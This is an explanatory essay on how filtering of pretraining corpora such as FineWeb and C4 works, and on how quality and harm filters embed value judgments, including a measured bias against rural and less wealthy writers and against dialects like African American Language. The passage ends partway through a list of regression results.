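# How Filtering Training Data Sets the Values of Language Models

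## How a training corpus is filtered

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It learns to do this from trillions of tokens of existing writing, mainly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The text a developer trains a model on is called its corpus. Most of a pretraining corpus usually comes from the public web, but it leaves out most of the web. Before training, automatic filters remove pages that look like spam, duplicate other pages, are badly written or contain material the developer considers harmful.

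Developers present this filtering mainly as an engineering technique for getting a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The same choices may also help determine which values a model expresses. To judge whether they do, readers need to know what the filters do and how engineers choose them.

### From web crawl to corpus

Many developers treat their filters as trade secrets, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released the English-language corpus FineWeb in 2024 together with its code and test models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasons for each step in building it. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts FineWeb's present size at more than 18.5 trillion tokens and describes a new web corpus that follows similar steps but deliberately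 omits quality filtering.

The raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored snapshots of websites since 2007. FineWeb is built entirely from 96 of these snapshots. Other developers add books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and computer code, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers.

First, a blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites. A text extractor then pulls the main text from each remaining page, leaving out menus and boilerplate. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on them scored clearly lower than models trained on the output of a stricter extractor. Next, a small classifier estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and the filter removes pages scoring below 0.65. Rule-based checks then count surface features. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and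 colleagues, 2026) lists typical rules: a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, and no more than 30% duplicate lines. After these steps, FineWeb contained about 36 trillion tokens.

The web is full of mirrors and reposts, so the next step removes near-copies. FineWeb uses MinHash, which cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, condenses them into 112 numerical fingerprints and divides these into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If *s* is the similarity of the two pages' five-word runs, the chance that the pages count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or 56% when *s* is 0.7 and 98.8% when it is 0.85. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster of duplicates.

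Penedo and colleagues got better models by removing duplicates within each of 96 snapshots separately, which kept 20 trillion tokens, than by removing them across all the snapshots together. They had assumed the second method would work best, but it left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them barely improved. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text that this method kept was worse than the nine tenths it removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

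Further rules brought the total down to 15 trillion. Some, such as a ban on pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, came from C4, a corpus that Google built in 2019. Others were new, including one that drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation.

The earlier filters mostly remove repetition and junk text. A quality filter then ranks what is left. Hugging Face's version keeps only pages that a classifier scores as educational, and the resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, is less than a tenth the size of FineWeb.

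| Stage of the FineWeb pipeline | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Blocked addresses, text extraction, language identification, first rule-based checks | about 36 trillion |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rule-based checks (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Educational quality filter (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

These counts begin after the first checks, which remove the most text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a newer open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures from the start, in documents instead of tokens. The crawl held 252.6 billion documents. Address blocklists, language identification and rules cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original, before any quality filter had run.

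Pipelines handle harmful text differently. FineWeb relies on the blocklist alone, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of toxic documents remain. C4 discards any page that contains a term from a list of "bad words". *OLMo* (2024) describes the Allen Institute's earlier corpus, Dolma, which has a content filter separate from its quality filter. Part of the content filter is a classifier that flags toxic text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline that combines blocked addresses with a dedicated classifier for "policy-prohibited data".

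Text that passes every filter is not all used equally often in training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then decided how often each of the 480 groups should appear. In one of their examples, the worst 40% of a topic is dropped and the best 5% appears seven times. To set the balance between topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the models' scores to predict which mixture would do best. Each model had 30 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The winning mixture strongly favoured science, mathematics and software.

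### Three filters and one forum post

Word lists, classifiers and language models reach their results by quite different routes. Take an invented post from a forum for new parents:

> night 3 and my nipples are cracked n sore. midwife said babys mouth should cover way more than the tip, so i tried feeding lying down n it helped loads. try that before u spend money on cream

A word list matches words regardless of subject, so it can remove a medical page as well as a pornographic one. If "nipples" is on the list, a rule like C4's removes the whole page, including whatever other parents wrote on it.

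A classifier compares the post with reference texts. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half ordinary web pages. The good examples were instructions paired with answers, of the kind developers use to train chatbots, and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of each half and combines that evidence into a score. The parent's post explains something, which may raise its score, but spellings like "n" and "babys" are presumably rarer in the good examples and would lower it. Only posts scoring in the top 10% are kept, so whoever picks the reference texts also decides whose writing passes. OpenAI used the same basic method for GPT-3, as Held explains in the Stanford lecture slides *Data,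 Data, and Data*. Its examples of good text came from GPT-2's corpus, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

A language model can rate the post against written instructions. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching children up to grade-school level. Under the instructions, a page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, a second if it addresses education but is superficial or disorganised, and a third if it is coherent and introduces concepts from school curricula. The parent's post would probably earn one or two points and miss the threshold of three, even if other parents would find it useful.

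Rating every page with a large model would take too much computation, so a small classifier learns to imitate the large model's ratings and scores the rest of the corpus. For FineWeb, this still took 6,000 hours of processor time. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) write in *propella-1* that this approach has been dominant since 2024. They object that a single score mixes different properties together, and propose rating 18 of them separately, including safety, commercial bias and depth of reasoning. Style can also affect the score. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

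### How engineers choose a filter

Engineers compare candidate filters by training a small model on the output of each and comparing the models' test scores, since they cannot read trillions of tokens themselves. Penedo and colleagues used models with 1.71 billion parameters, identical except for their training text, and averaged each model's results on eight standard tests. These included MMLU, which has exam questions from many academic subjects, and ARC, which has school science questions. The team measured more than 50 features of web pages, turned the promising ones into 16 candidate rules and kept the three that raised scores most, including the punctuation rule. In all, they trained over 70 models.

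In filtering, the "quality" of a text means its effect on the model's performance, and human opinion of the writing plays little part. In its write-up of FineWeb, Hugging Face explains that text counts as lower quality because it "lowers the performance of the model". Li and colleagues found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use in identifying good training text, and they chose their filter by scores on a suite of 53 tasks instead. They note that the suite does not cover fairness, multilingual ability or safety.

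The procedure assumes that a filter which helps a small model will also help a large one. This seems to be mostly true. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 corpora and found that rankings from models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus for a model of 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), predictions tended to fail only when the small model was some 370 times smaller than the large one. Wang, Wu and colleagues write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that data teams at frontier companies routinely make critical decisions this way. But they found that a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step alters the model, reversed the ranking of two versions of the same corpus. Training the small models at a far lower learning rate than usual made the rankings much more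 dependable.

### Why developers filter at all

A developer can train on only a limited number of tokens, and a model learns more from some tokens than from others. When Penedo and colleagues trained identical models on 350 billion tokens each, replacing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. Training on FineWeb-Edu also took 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took 300 billion tokens with the next-best open corpus. Results also depend on the details of the filter. With everything else fixed, Li and colleagues got a combined benchmark score of 41.0 using their chatbot-style reference texts and 35.7 using Wikipedia.

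This advantage may not last. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a sample of Common Crawl and trained models on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version for as long as training was useful and their budget allowed. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters, once they had gone over the text enough times, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, including one that kept just 2.1% of the tokens. Filters remove usable text along with the junk, and a large enough model appears able to train on junk without harming the rest of what it learns.

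Mohri and colleagues project that, for the whole of Common Crawl, training without a filter becomes the best option at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest existing pretraining runs. The figure is rough because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool of 240 trillion, and they still expect filtering to matter wherever computing power is the limiting factor. Their main measure was how well a model predicts text, so the result doesn't address a developer's reasons for removing hateful or dangerous pages.

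### Where filtering falls in the sequence of training

Olmo 3 was trained in the usual order. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on a more carefully chosen corpus of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. Under a quarter of that corpus came from the best Common Crawl pages. After a short further run on long documents, they had a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. These stages used over 90% of the compute.

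Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which it produced its own answers and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Post-training took about nine days for the larger version of Olmo 3, compared with 47 days for everything before it.

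"Alignment" is the effort to make a model behave as its makers intend, but developers normally use the word only for post-training. Penedo and colleagues use it that way when they list the limits of their FineWeb experiments, noting that they tested their models "without any further instruction tuning or alignment".

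## What it means to say that a filter specifies values

Developers who use "alignment" only for post-training imply that a pretraining filter has little to do with a model's values. The opposite claim, that a filter helps to specify those values, needs a definition of "specify" that covers only some of a developer's choices. Almost everything a developer does affects the model somehow, so a definition that counted any effect would make the claim trivially true.

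### Value specification

Engineers normally work from a specification, a detailed statement of what a machine must do. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts names alphabetically. Before writing it, someone has to decide how to treat the apostrophe in "O'Donnell" and what to do if some of the names are in Arabic script. Conversation is much harder to specify, so researchers define language tasks largely through data. They collect example inputs with desirable outputs and choose a method for scoring how close a system comes to those outputs. Training text can specify values in a similar way, by showing a model what to say where nobody has written a rule.

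A developer's choice specifies a model's values if the developer could have chosen differently, a different choice would have given the model different values, and the developer could have foreseen that kind of difference. A model's "values" here are patterns in what it recommends, condemns or treats as normal, whether or not it believes anything. Specification comes in degrees, and a filter specifies little if post-training overwrites most of its effect.

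Specifying values is different from bias, which is a departure from some standard, such as equal error rates for different groups. A harm filter that removed every racist page and nothing else would make no errors, but it could still help to specify the model's values. A filter that wrongly dropped more recipes than car manuals would be biased, but it might not change the model's values. Machine learning also has a technical term, "inductive bias", for the assumptions that any learning method needs to generalise. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, points out that these assumptions need not discriminate against anyone.

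Not every causal influence on a model's values is a specification of them. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four senses in which a choice can be "value-laden". Values may justify the choice or motivate the person making it. They may also shape it indirectly, as when a thrifty mother lists the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter and her son picks the cutest from her list. Or the choice may help or harm something people value, as when city commissioners build pickleball courts and the town's factions fight over them. Value specification is closest to this last sense, but it requires control and foresight, and the effect has to be on the model's values. If a server failure kept some websites out of Common Crawl, the model's values might be different, but no developer would have specified them.

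Limits on capability also differ from values. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung notes that a system may fail to win a video game because it pursues some other goal or because it plays badly. One way to tell the difference in a language model is to supply whatever it may lack. A good leaflet in the prompt should help a model that gives poor advice on breastfeeding because it has read nothing on the subject, but it probably won't help one that treats the subject as indecent. Dung warns that the distinction is hard to draw in practice, since training on human ratings, which is meant to align models, also improves their scores on tests of ability. Similarly, a model that has seen little of a dialect may both write it badly and "correct" people who use it.

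### The argument in five premises

With this definition, the case that filters specify values unnoticed runs as follows:

1. Data cannot tell a developer which text to keep, so every filter needs a criterion from somewhere else.
2. Different criteria produce systematically different corpora.
3. Those differences change what the trained model expresses or favours.
4. A controllable choice with foreseeable effects on a model's values specifies those values, even if nobody intends it to.
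5. Developers do not deliberate over these choices as choices about values.

Premises 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that filters specify values. Premise 5, that hardly anyone treats them that way, could be false even if the others were true.

### Do benchmarks settle what quality is?

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that quality filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment" about which text is good enough to include. Engineers often treat this filtering as neutral data preparation. Many would answer that quality is a technical property, and that they can prove this by comparing benchmark scores.

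Philosophers disagree about how far this kind of defence succeeds. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies to machine learning the arguments against value-free science, which hold that data never single out one conclusion, so something else must help decide which to draw. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers part of this reasoning too quick, because engineers often have good epistemic reasons (reasons to do with truth and knowledge) for preferring one learning algorithm to another. But both begin by setting aside the selection of training data as a separate stage where values can enter. Sterkenburg's example is a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits from postcodes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Someone had to judge those envelopes representative enough for the purpose, and the developers reported errors on styles of handwriting missing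 from the training set.

Which filter is best depends on the benchmark used to compare them, and benchmark results can't settle which benchmark to use. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text that classifiers had selected using various sets of reference texts. The models scored best on ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC's science questions, when ARC-Easy itself was the reference, which meant that the classifier rated text as high-quality if it resembled the test.

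With two of the other reference sets, strict filtering still raised test scores, but it left models worse at predicting the reference texts than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Nait Saada and colleagues explain this by what the classifier calculates. If p_ref is the probability of a page among the reference texts and p_web its probability in the ordinary web pool, an ideal classifier gives the page a score of

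p_ref / (p_ref + p_web).

Suppose page A has a probability of 2 in a million among the reference texts and 1 in a million in the pool, while page B has a probability of 10 in a million among the reference texts and 20 in a million in the pool. Page B is five times as typical of the reference texts, but it scores only 0.33, while page A scores 0.67. The classifier gives higher scores to pages that are unusual for the web, so a page can score low simply because many people write that way.

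Nait Saada and colleagues also tested for quality in a way that didn't depend on resemblance. They reasoned that because cleaner text is easier to learn from, training on it should sometimes improve a model's performance on messy text more than training on the messy text itself. They found this effect when they mixed clean and deliberately corrupted documents, but not in the text the classifiers selected. They conclude that the classifiers measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality.

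Whether a filter appears to help also depends on the test used. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models eventually did best without any filter, but they mainly measured how well the models predicted text from three collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the machine-written Cosmopedia. C4 and FineWeb-Edu were themselves filtered, so even the evidence for dropping filters comes partly from tests on filtered text.

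Other standards of good writing, such as factual reliability and literary prizes, also give different results. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 quality filter, ran it on about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference in the scores. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored below fan fiction. A developer who wants a model that answers science questions still has a sound technical reason to use a filter that improves benchmark scores, but deciding that the corpus should serve that purpose is a judgment.

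### How sure to be before removing a text

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as harmful, a developer would still have to decide how certain to be before removing a page. Philosophers of science call the danger of getting such a decision wrong "inductive risk". Douglas, in *Values in Science*, traces the argument about this risk to Richard Rudner, who wrote in 1953 that "no scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified". A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Douglas's example, weaker evidence may justify using a new drug for a disease that is usually fatal and has no treatment than for a mild disease that doctors can already treat.

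Values here help to set the standard of evidence but do not determine what the evidence shows. Douglas contrasts this with a "direct" role, in which, as quoted in *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science*, values act as "stand-alone reasons to motivate our choices". Harm filters involve both roles. People usually decide to remove hate speech because it is hateful, which is a direct use of values. Values enter indirectly when they weigh possible errors to choose how confident a classifier must be.

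Karaca shows how the weighing works in classifiers that sort cases into two groups. A bank can err by refusing a reliable borrower or by lending to an unreliable one, and it has to assign a cost to each mistake. The same approach gives a rule for harm filters. Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful, C_remove the cost of removing a harmless text and C_keep the cost of keeping a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A removed text is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of removing it is (1 − *p*) × C_remove. The expected cost of keeping it is *p* × C_keep. Removal is the cheaper option when

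*p* × C_keep > (1 − *p*) × C_remove,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_remove / (C_remove + C_keep).

The right-hand side is the threshold. A developer who picks a threshold has therefore implicitly put a price on one error in terms of the other:

| Remove a text when *p* exceeds | Implied judgment |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | A wrongful removal is a quarter as bad as a wrongful retention |
| 0.5 | The two errors are equally bad |
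| 0.8 | A wrongful removal is four times as bad as a wrongful retention |
| 0.95 | A wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a wrongful retention |

If 1,000 posts each have a 30% chance of being harmful, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 removes them all, losing about 700 harmless posts along with about 300 harmful ones. At 0.8 it keeps them all, including the harmful ones. Studying the posts more closely might improve the estimates, but it would not show which outcome is worse. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 still implies an answer because, as Karaca explains, a classifier built simply to be right as often as possible treats both errors as equally bad.

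The rule simplifies by treating each text separately. Losing half of everything a small community has written may matter a lot, even though losing one harmless post out of billions hardly matters. The rule also adds up harms that fall on different people. Wrongful removals mostly hurt the writers and the users who resemble them, while a model that repeats abuse also embarrasses the company. A developer who counted only the harm to the company would probably choose a low threshold.

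The trade-off is usually even harder to see in quality filters. In the method Nait Saada and colleagues studied, the developer chooses what share of pages to keep, such as the top 10%, and the threshold is whatever score produces that share. Whether a page passes therefore depends on the quality of the other pages in the pool, and nobody has to state how bad it would be to lose it.

#### When scores run too high for one dialect

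The table holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated for most writing but overstates the odds of harm fourfold for one dialect. A score of 0.8 means odds of four to one, so the true odds for a post in that dialect are one to one. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 therefore removes the dialect's posts once they are more than 50% likely to be harmful, but removes other posts only above 80%. In effect, removing a harmless post counts as four times as bad as keeping a harmful one for most writers, but only equally bad for speakers of the dialect. If the classifier overstated the odds 16 times, the filter would remove the dialect's posts once they were more than 20% likely to be harmful.

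To undo a fourfold error, the developer could raise the threshold for that dialect to about 0.94 or correct the scores. Both remedies require someone to notice the problem and recognise the dialect reliably. Such an error is plausible. Gururangan and colleagues cite research finding that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, match the attitudes of annotators who tend to perceive African American Language (AAL) as more toxic. AAL is the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans.

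#### Could engineers leave the weighing to others?

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them, and let others act on those probabilities. Karaca retells Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey face very different consequences if they are wrong, so no single verdict on the vaccine suits both.

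A corpus builder could follow this advice by publishing every page with its scores and letting each developer choose a threshold. That would be an improvement, since a children's tutor and a tool for content moderators need different text. But the developer would still have to decide which pages to drop or, if they sample doubtful pages less often instead, how much less often.

The scores also depend on earlier judgments. Douglas notes that Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and argued that assigning a probability also means deciding that it has enough support. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion on other grounds, including the form in which advisers have to report their results. A filter's output has an especially crude form, because each page is either included in the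 corpus or excluded.

### Would an unfiltered corpus be neutral?

Filters differ greatly in how much text they keep. In Mohri and colleagues' sample of Common Crawl, a filter for English kept 28.2% of the tokens, a rule against repetition kept 45.3%, and a full set of such rules kept 13%. The amount kept doesn't show whether a filter systematically favours some people's writing. Gururangan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 filter favoured school newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places.

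A developer can't avoid taking sides by not filtering, because the raw crawl is already a selection. It holds only the public web pages that the crawler reached, so it leaves out people who never post. It represents everyone else in proportion to how much they publish, and a spammer with a million pages counts a million times as much as someone with one. Gururangan and colleagues say that nobody can collect a uniform random sample of everything people write, and that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus".

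A related proposal is to choose at random. Ward discusses a "randomizer reply" to arguments that values are unavoidable in science, which is that a scientist could always flip a coin when the evidence leaves a choice open. By Ward's definitions, a coin flip can keep values from motivating the particular choice, but the result may still help or harm things people care about. Similarly, a random tenth of the crawl would keep the web's proportions and their effects on what a model learns.

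The objection is partly right about responsibility. A developer who trains on the raw crawl adopts proportions that millions of other people created, while one who filters it with a word list creates a new distortion. That may be a reason to blame the second developer more, but it doesn't make the web's proportions a natural baseline for measuring how distorted other datasets are.

### Whether a model's values follow its corpus

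A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters for the finished model. Large models seem to cope well with junk text, and in Mohri and colleagues' experiments some even improved when the researchers added pages with the words in random order. Moderate changes to the corpus might therefore have little effect on the model.

But the same researchers expect harm from changing what follows a given context, as distinct from changing the mix of contexts a model sees. More pages about sport and fewer about cooking would change the mix. Enough pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen would change what follows "The capital of France is", and the model would learn the wrong answer.

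Filters can cause both kinds of change. Suppose parents disagree about whether babies should sleep in their parents' bed, and those in favour mostly write informal forum posts while those against mostly write formal articles. A filter that keeps mostly formal prose would then change how sentences about sharing a bed with a baby tend to end, although it contains no rule about babies. In a quick check of the crawl, Mohri and colleagues found far more pages supporting the correct answers to exam questions than contradicting them. This suggests that filtering is unlikely to change which answer is most common for most facts, but it could more easily do so for the many questions of value that have no such majority.

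This shows how a corpus could shape values, but it doesn't show that the effect is strong in practice. Post-training may reverse the effect, which may also differ from what one would expect. Mohri and colleagues cite one study arguing that pretraining on toxic text makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later. Of the five premises, this one depends most on experiments.

### Specifying without intending to

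In everyday speech, specifying something implies intending it, as when an architect specifies oak. Gururangan and colleagues call the GPT-3 filter's tendency to favor text from wealthy places an "unintended consequence", so it can sound odd to say that OpenAI's engineers specified that tendency.

AI researchers, however, already use "specify" for outcomes nobody intended. Dung mentions "reward misspecification", in which designers give a system a goal other than the one they intended. The phrase would be a contradiction if people could specify only what they intended. What the system learns to pursue depends on the reward it receives, and a corpus likewise affects a model regardless of what its builders intended.

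Douglas's account of responsibility also supports this view. Douglas argues that scientists must consider what would follow if they were wrong, because everyone has a duty to be neither reckless nor negligent. Recklessness means knowingly running an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to consider a risk that one should have considered. Neither requires wanting the bad result. For people who build filters, this duty grows as researchers learn more about filters. The engineers who built the GPT-3 filter in 2020 could perhaps say that nobody had measured its social effects, but a team that copies the method today can consult published measurements.

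Intention still affects how much blame a developer deserves and what outsiders can infer. For example, a model's unintended preference for formal English is poor evidence of what the company wants. Readers who would rather keep "specify" for deliberate acts can say that filters "set values by default", but the developer has the same reasons to examine the filter either way.

The definition also covers only foreseeable effects, though developers need to foresee them only in general terms. For example, they can predict that a classifier trained on encyclopedias and books will tend to score slang low, but not how removing one website would affect a model's opinion of one politician.

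### Does anyone treat these choices as value choices?

The best-developed criticism of unexamined values in this field is Dung's argument that alignment research is "strongly value-laden". Dung applies this term to a science if errors are likely and matter directly to society, and if its central claims are "mixed", meaning that they are empirical but contain a term whose definition depends on a value judgment. "This training makes the model more helpful" is a mixed claim. Someone who thinks that long, demanding answers are more helpful than users' ratings suggest may conclude that training on those ratings works less well than its developers report.

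Dung then looked at a selection of well-known alignment studies and found that none of their abstracts labels an assumption as ethical or normative. One influential paper let paid crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, then reported its main results without presenting them as conditional on that choice. Dung acknowledges that only a comprehensive review could show how common this is. Dung worries that results may rest on unjustified assumptions and that researchers may impose their own values on the public under the appearance of science. The proposed remedies include stating contestable assumptions openly and having panels of ordinary citizens examine them.

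The researchers have a respectable defence in the philosopher Betz's argument that scientists can stay neutral by making conditional claims of the form "if you accept these values, then this follows." A filtering paper could say that a certain filter is best if the goal is a high average on eight named tests. Dung replies that, whether or not this could work in principle, alignment researchers do not consistently do it. To do so, they would have to identify their ethical assumptions as ethical, present their main results as depending on them, and mention reasonable alternatives. Li and colleagues partly met this standard for filters by stating what their tests leave out.

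Dung does not discuss filtering, and considers much of machine learning less value-laden than alignment research. Harm filters still seem to meet Dung's criteria, since "toxic" and "harmful" are clearly mixed terms. "Quality" is harder to classify, because it is a technical term when defined as whatever raises a benchmark score, but becomes a mixed term once someone takes it to mean that the rejected text was bad.

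The claim that nobody deliberates is therefore too strong for harm filters. Developers remove hate speech and pornography because they object to them, even if they rarely explain why they chose one threshold over another. The claim fits quality filters much better. Gururangan and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers rarely gave explicit reasons for the texts they included. Many companies keep their filters secret, so they may also debate these questions in private.

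### Four hard cases

Some choices in removing duplicates are purely technical. When two pages are nearly identical, it makes no difference to a model's values which one the developer keeps. It is less clear whether the choice of how widely to search for copies affects those values. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates only within each snapshot of the web, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times in the corpus, while a short-lived forum thread may appear once. That plausibly favours established institutions. The choice would specify values only if the extra copies changed what the model favours, and testing that would take an experiment.

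**Language identification** mainly limits a model's abilities. A model trained on an English-only corpus will be bad at Indonesian, but we can infer little about its values from that alone. However, the corpus also loses the moral and political views that people express mostly in Indonesian. The filter can remove English pages too. FineWeb keeps a page only if its estimated probability of being English is at least 0.65. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold treats losing an English page as only about half as bad as keeping a non-English one. If the scores run low for English dialects, the filter removes more of their speakers' writing.

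Cruder rules raise the same problem. Mohri and colleagues tested one that requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight, including "the", "and" and "that". The forum post about breastfeeding would pass because it contains each of those three words once. A shorter message from the same parent, who often writes "n" for "and", might fail.

**Removing weapons instructions** is almost the reverse of quality filtering. The developer openly acts on a value, preventing mass death, but the filter mainly changes what the model can do, so by the definition it does not specify the model's values. If someone pasted the missing instructions into a prompt, the model might be just as willing to help as before. The developer may also reasonably accept losing many harmless pages. If keeping a dangerous page is 99 times as bad as losing a harmless one, the filter should remove any page whose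 probability of being dangerous is above 0.01. That could also remove a good deal of ordinary chemistry, public health advice and writing about arms control, and losing enough of the writing about arms control might begin to affect what the model says about war.

Using the raw crawl can also specify values. The developer could have filtered it, and can foresee that the model will learn from spam, pornography and abuse at the rates they occur on the web. If that changes what the model favours, all three conditions hold. The definition still excludes many choices, such as the file format of the corpus, that have no foreseeable effect on values. Even "raw" text can reflect earlier selection. The unfiltered text that Mohri and colleagues used came from web pages collected before 2023, and a program had already selected which parts of each page to keep as text.

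## Quality filters and the dialects they remove

Even a raw crawl is a selection, so the main question about a filter is whose writing it keeps more or less often than other people's. Researchers have studied this most closely for quality filters. The results depend on how developers define quality, and they have used several definitions.

### What filters count as quality

One meaning of quality is resemblance to admired texts. GPT-3's filter gave high scores to pages that resembled Wikipedia, books or pages Reddit users had linked to. A fairly narrow group of people wrote or chose those texts. Gururangan and colleagues report that in 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked corpus, 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered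 Large Language Models* (2026), filtering for text like Wikipedia's mainly preserves third-person Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal register.

A quality filter can score the same page high or low depending on its reference texts. The DataComp-LM classifier scores questions and answers higher than encyclopedic prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built in the same way and found that it gave many well-formed, informative texts a 0% chance of being high quality. News articles seem to have scored low because they appeared among the ordinary web pages used as bad examples, while the good examples were all in question-and-answer form. GPT-3's filter, by contrast, scores professional news highly.

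FineWeb-Edu selects pages by a rating of their educational value rather than by resemblance. A page needs three points to be kept, and the third requires text "appropriate for educational use". *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses these rating instructions for other languages, adding only the name of the language. The criteria for the first three points do not mention dialect. But American classrooms usually enforce White Mainstream English (WME), the variety treated as standard in the United States, so text that resembles school material will mostly be in WME.

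Style also affects the rating. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran the Wikipedia-rewriting experiment mentioned earlier. Rewriting raised the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. They also asked master's students to rate 100 pages using the original instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's, but the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages because the sample consisted of pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

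Engineers usually apply the third meaning of quality, benchmark gain, when they choose between scoring methods or cut-offs. Penedo and colleagues set FineWeb-Edu's threshold at a score of 3 because it best balanced results on knowledge and reasoning tests against results on other tests, such as HellaSwag. These tests have their own style. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted benchmark questions into a large web corpus and scored everything with several classifiers. The DataComp-LM classifier ranked the questions so high that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a model about 20 times as likely to be trained on one.

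*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) notes that common benchmarks draw on video captions and academic exams, which are unlikely to contain African American Language (AAL). A filter could therefore remove nearly all the AAL in a corpus without lowering a model's scores on those benchmarks.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Sociolinguists use the term "language ideology" for beliefs, often unspoken, that justify how a society uses and ranks varieties of language. One example is the belief that standard English is inherently clearer or more correct than other varieties. Gururangan and colleagues argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some language ideology, and in 2022 they published the first attempt to measure the ideology in GPT-3's filter.

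The researchers rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from 240 million words of ordinary web text, and it classified about 92% of a test set correctly. Web pages seldom reveal where their authors live, so the researchers used school newspapers, which can be traced to a school's location. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census and education data. Using a single genre also kept differences between genres from being mistaken for differences between social groups.

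Newspapers scored higher where more adults had degrees (a correlation of 0.30) and homes cost more (0.27), and lower in rural counties (−0.30) and where more people had voted Republican in 2016 (−0.33). These features overlap, so the team used a regression to estimate the separate effect of several of them across 968 schools. With the other factors held fixed, the average quality score rose by about one percentage point for each of these differences:

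- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with degrees
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

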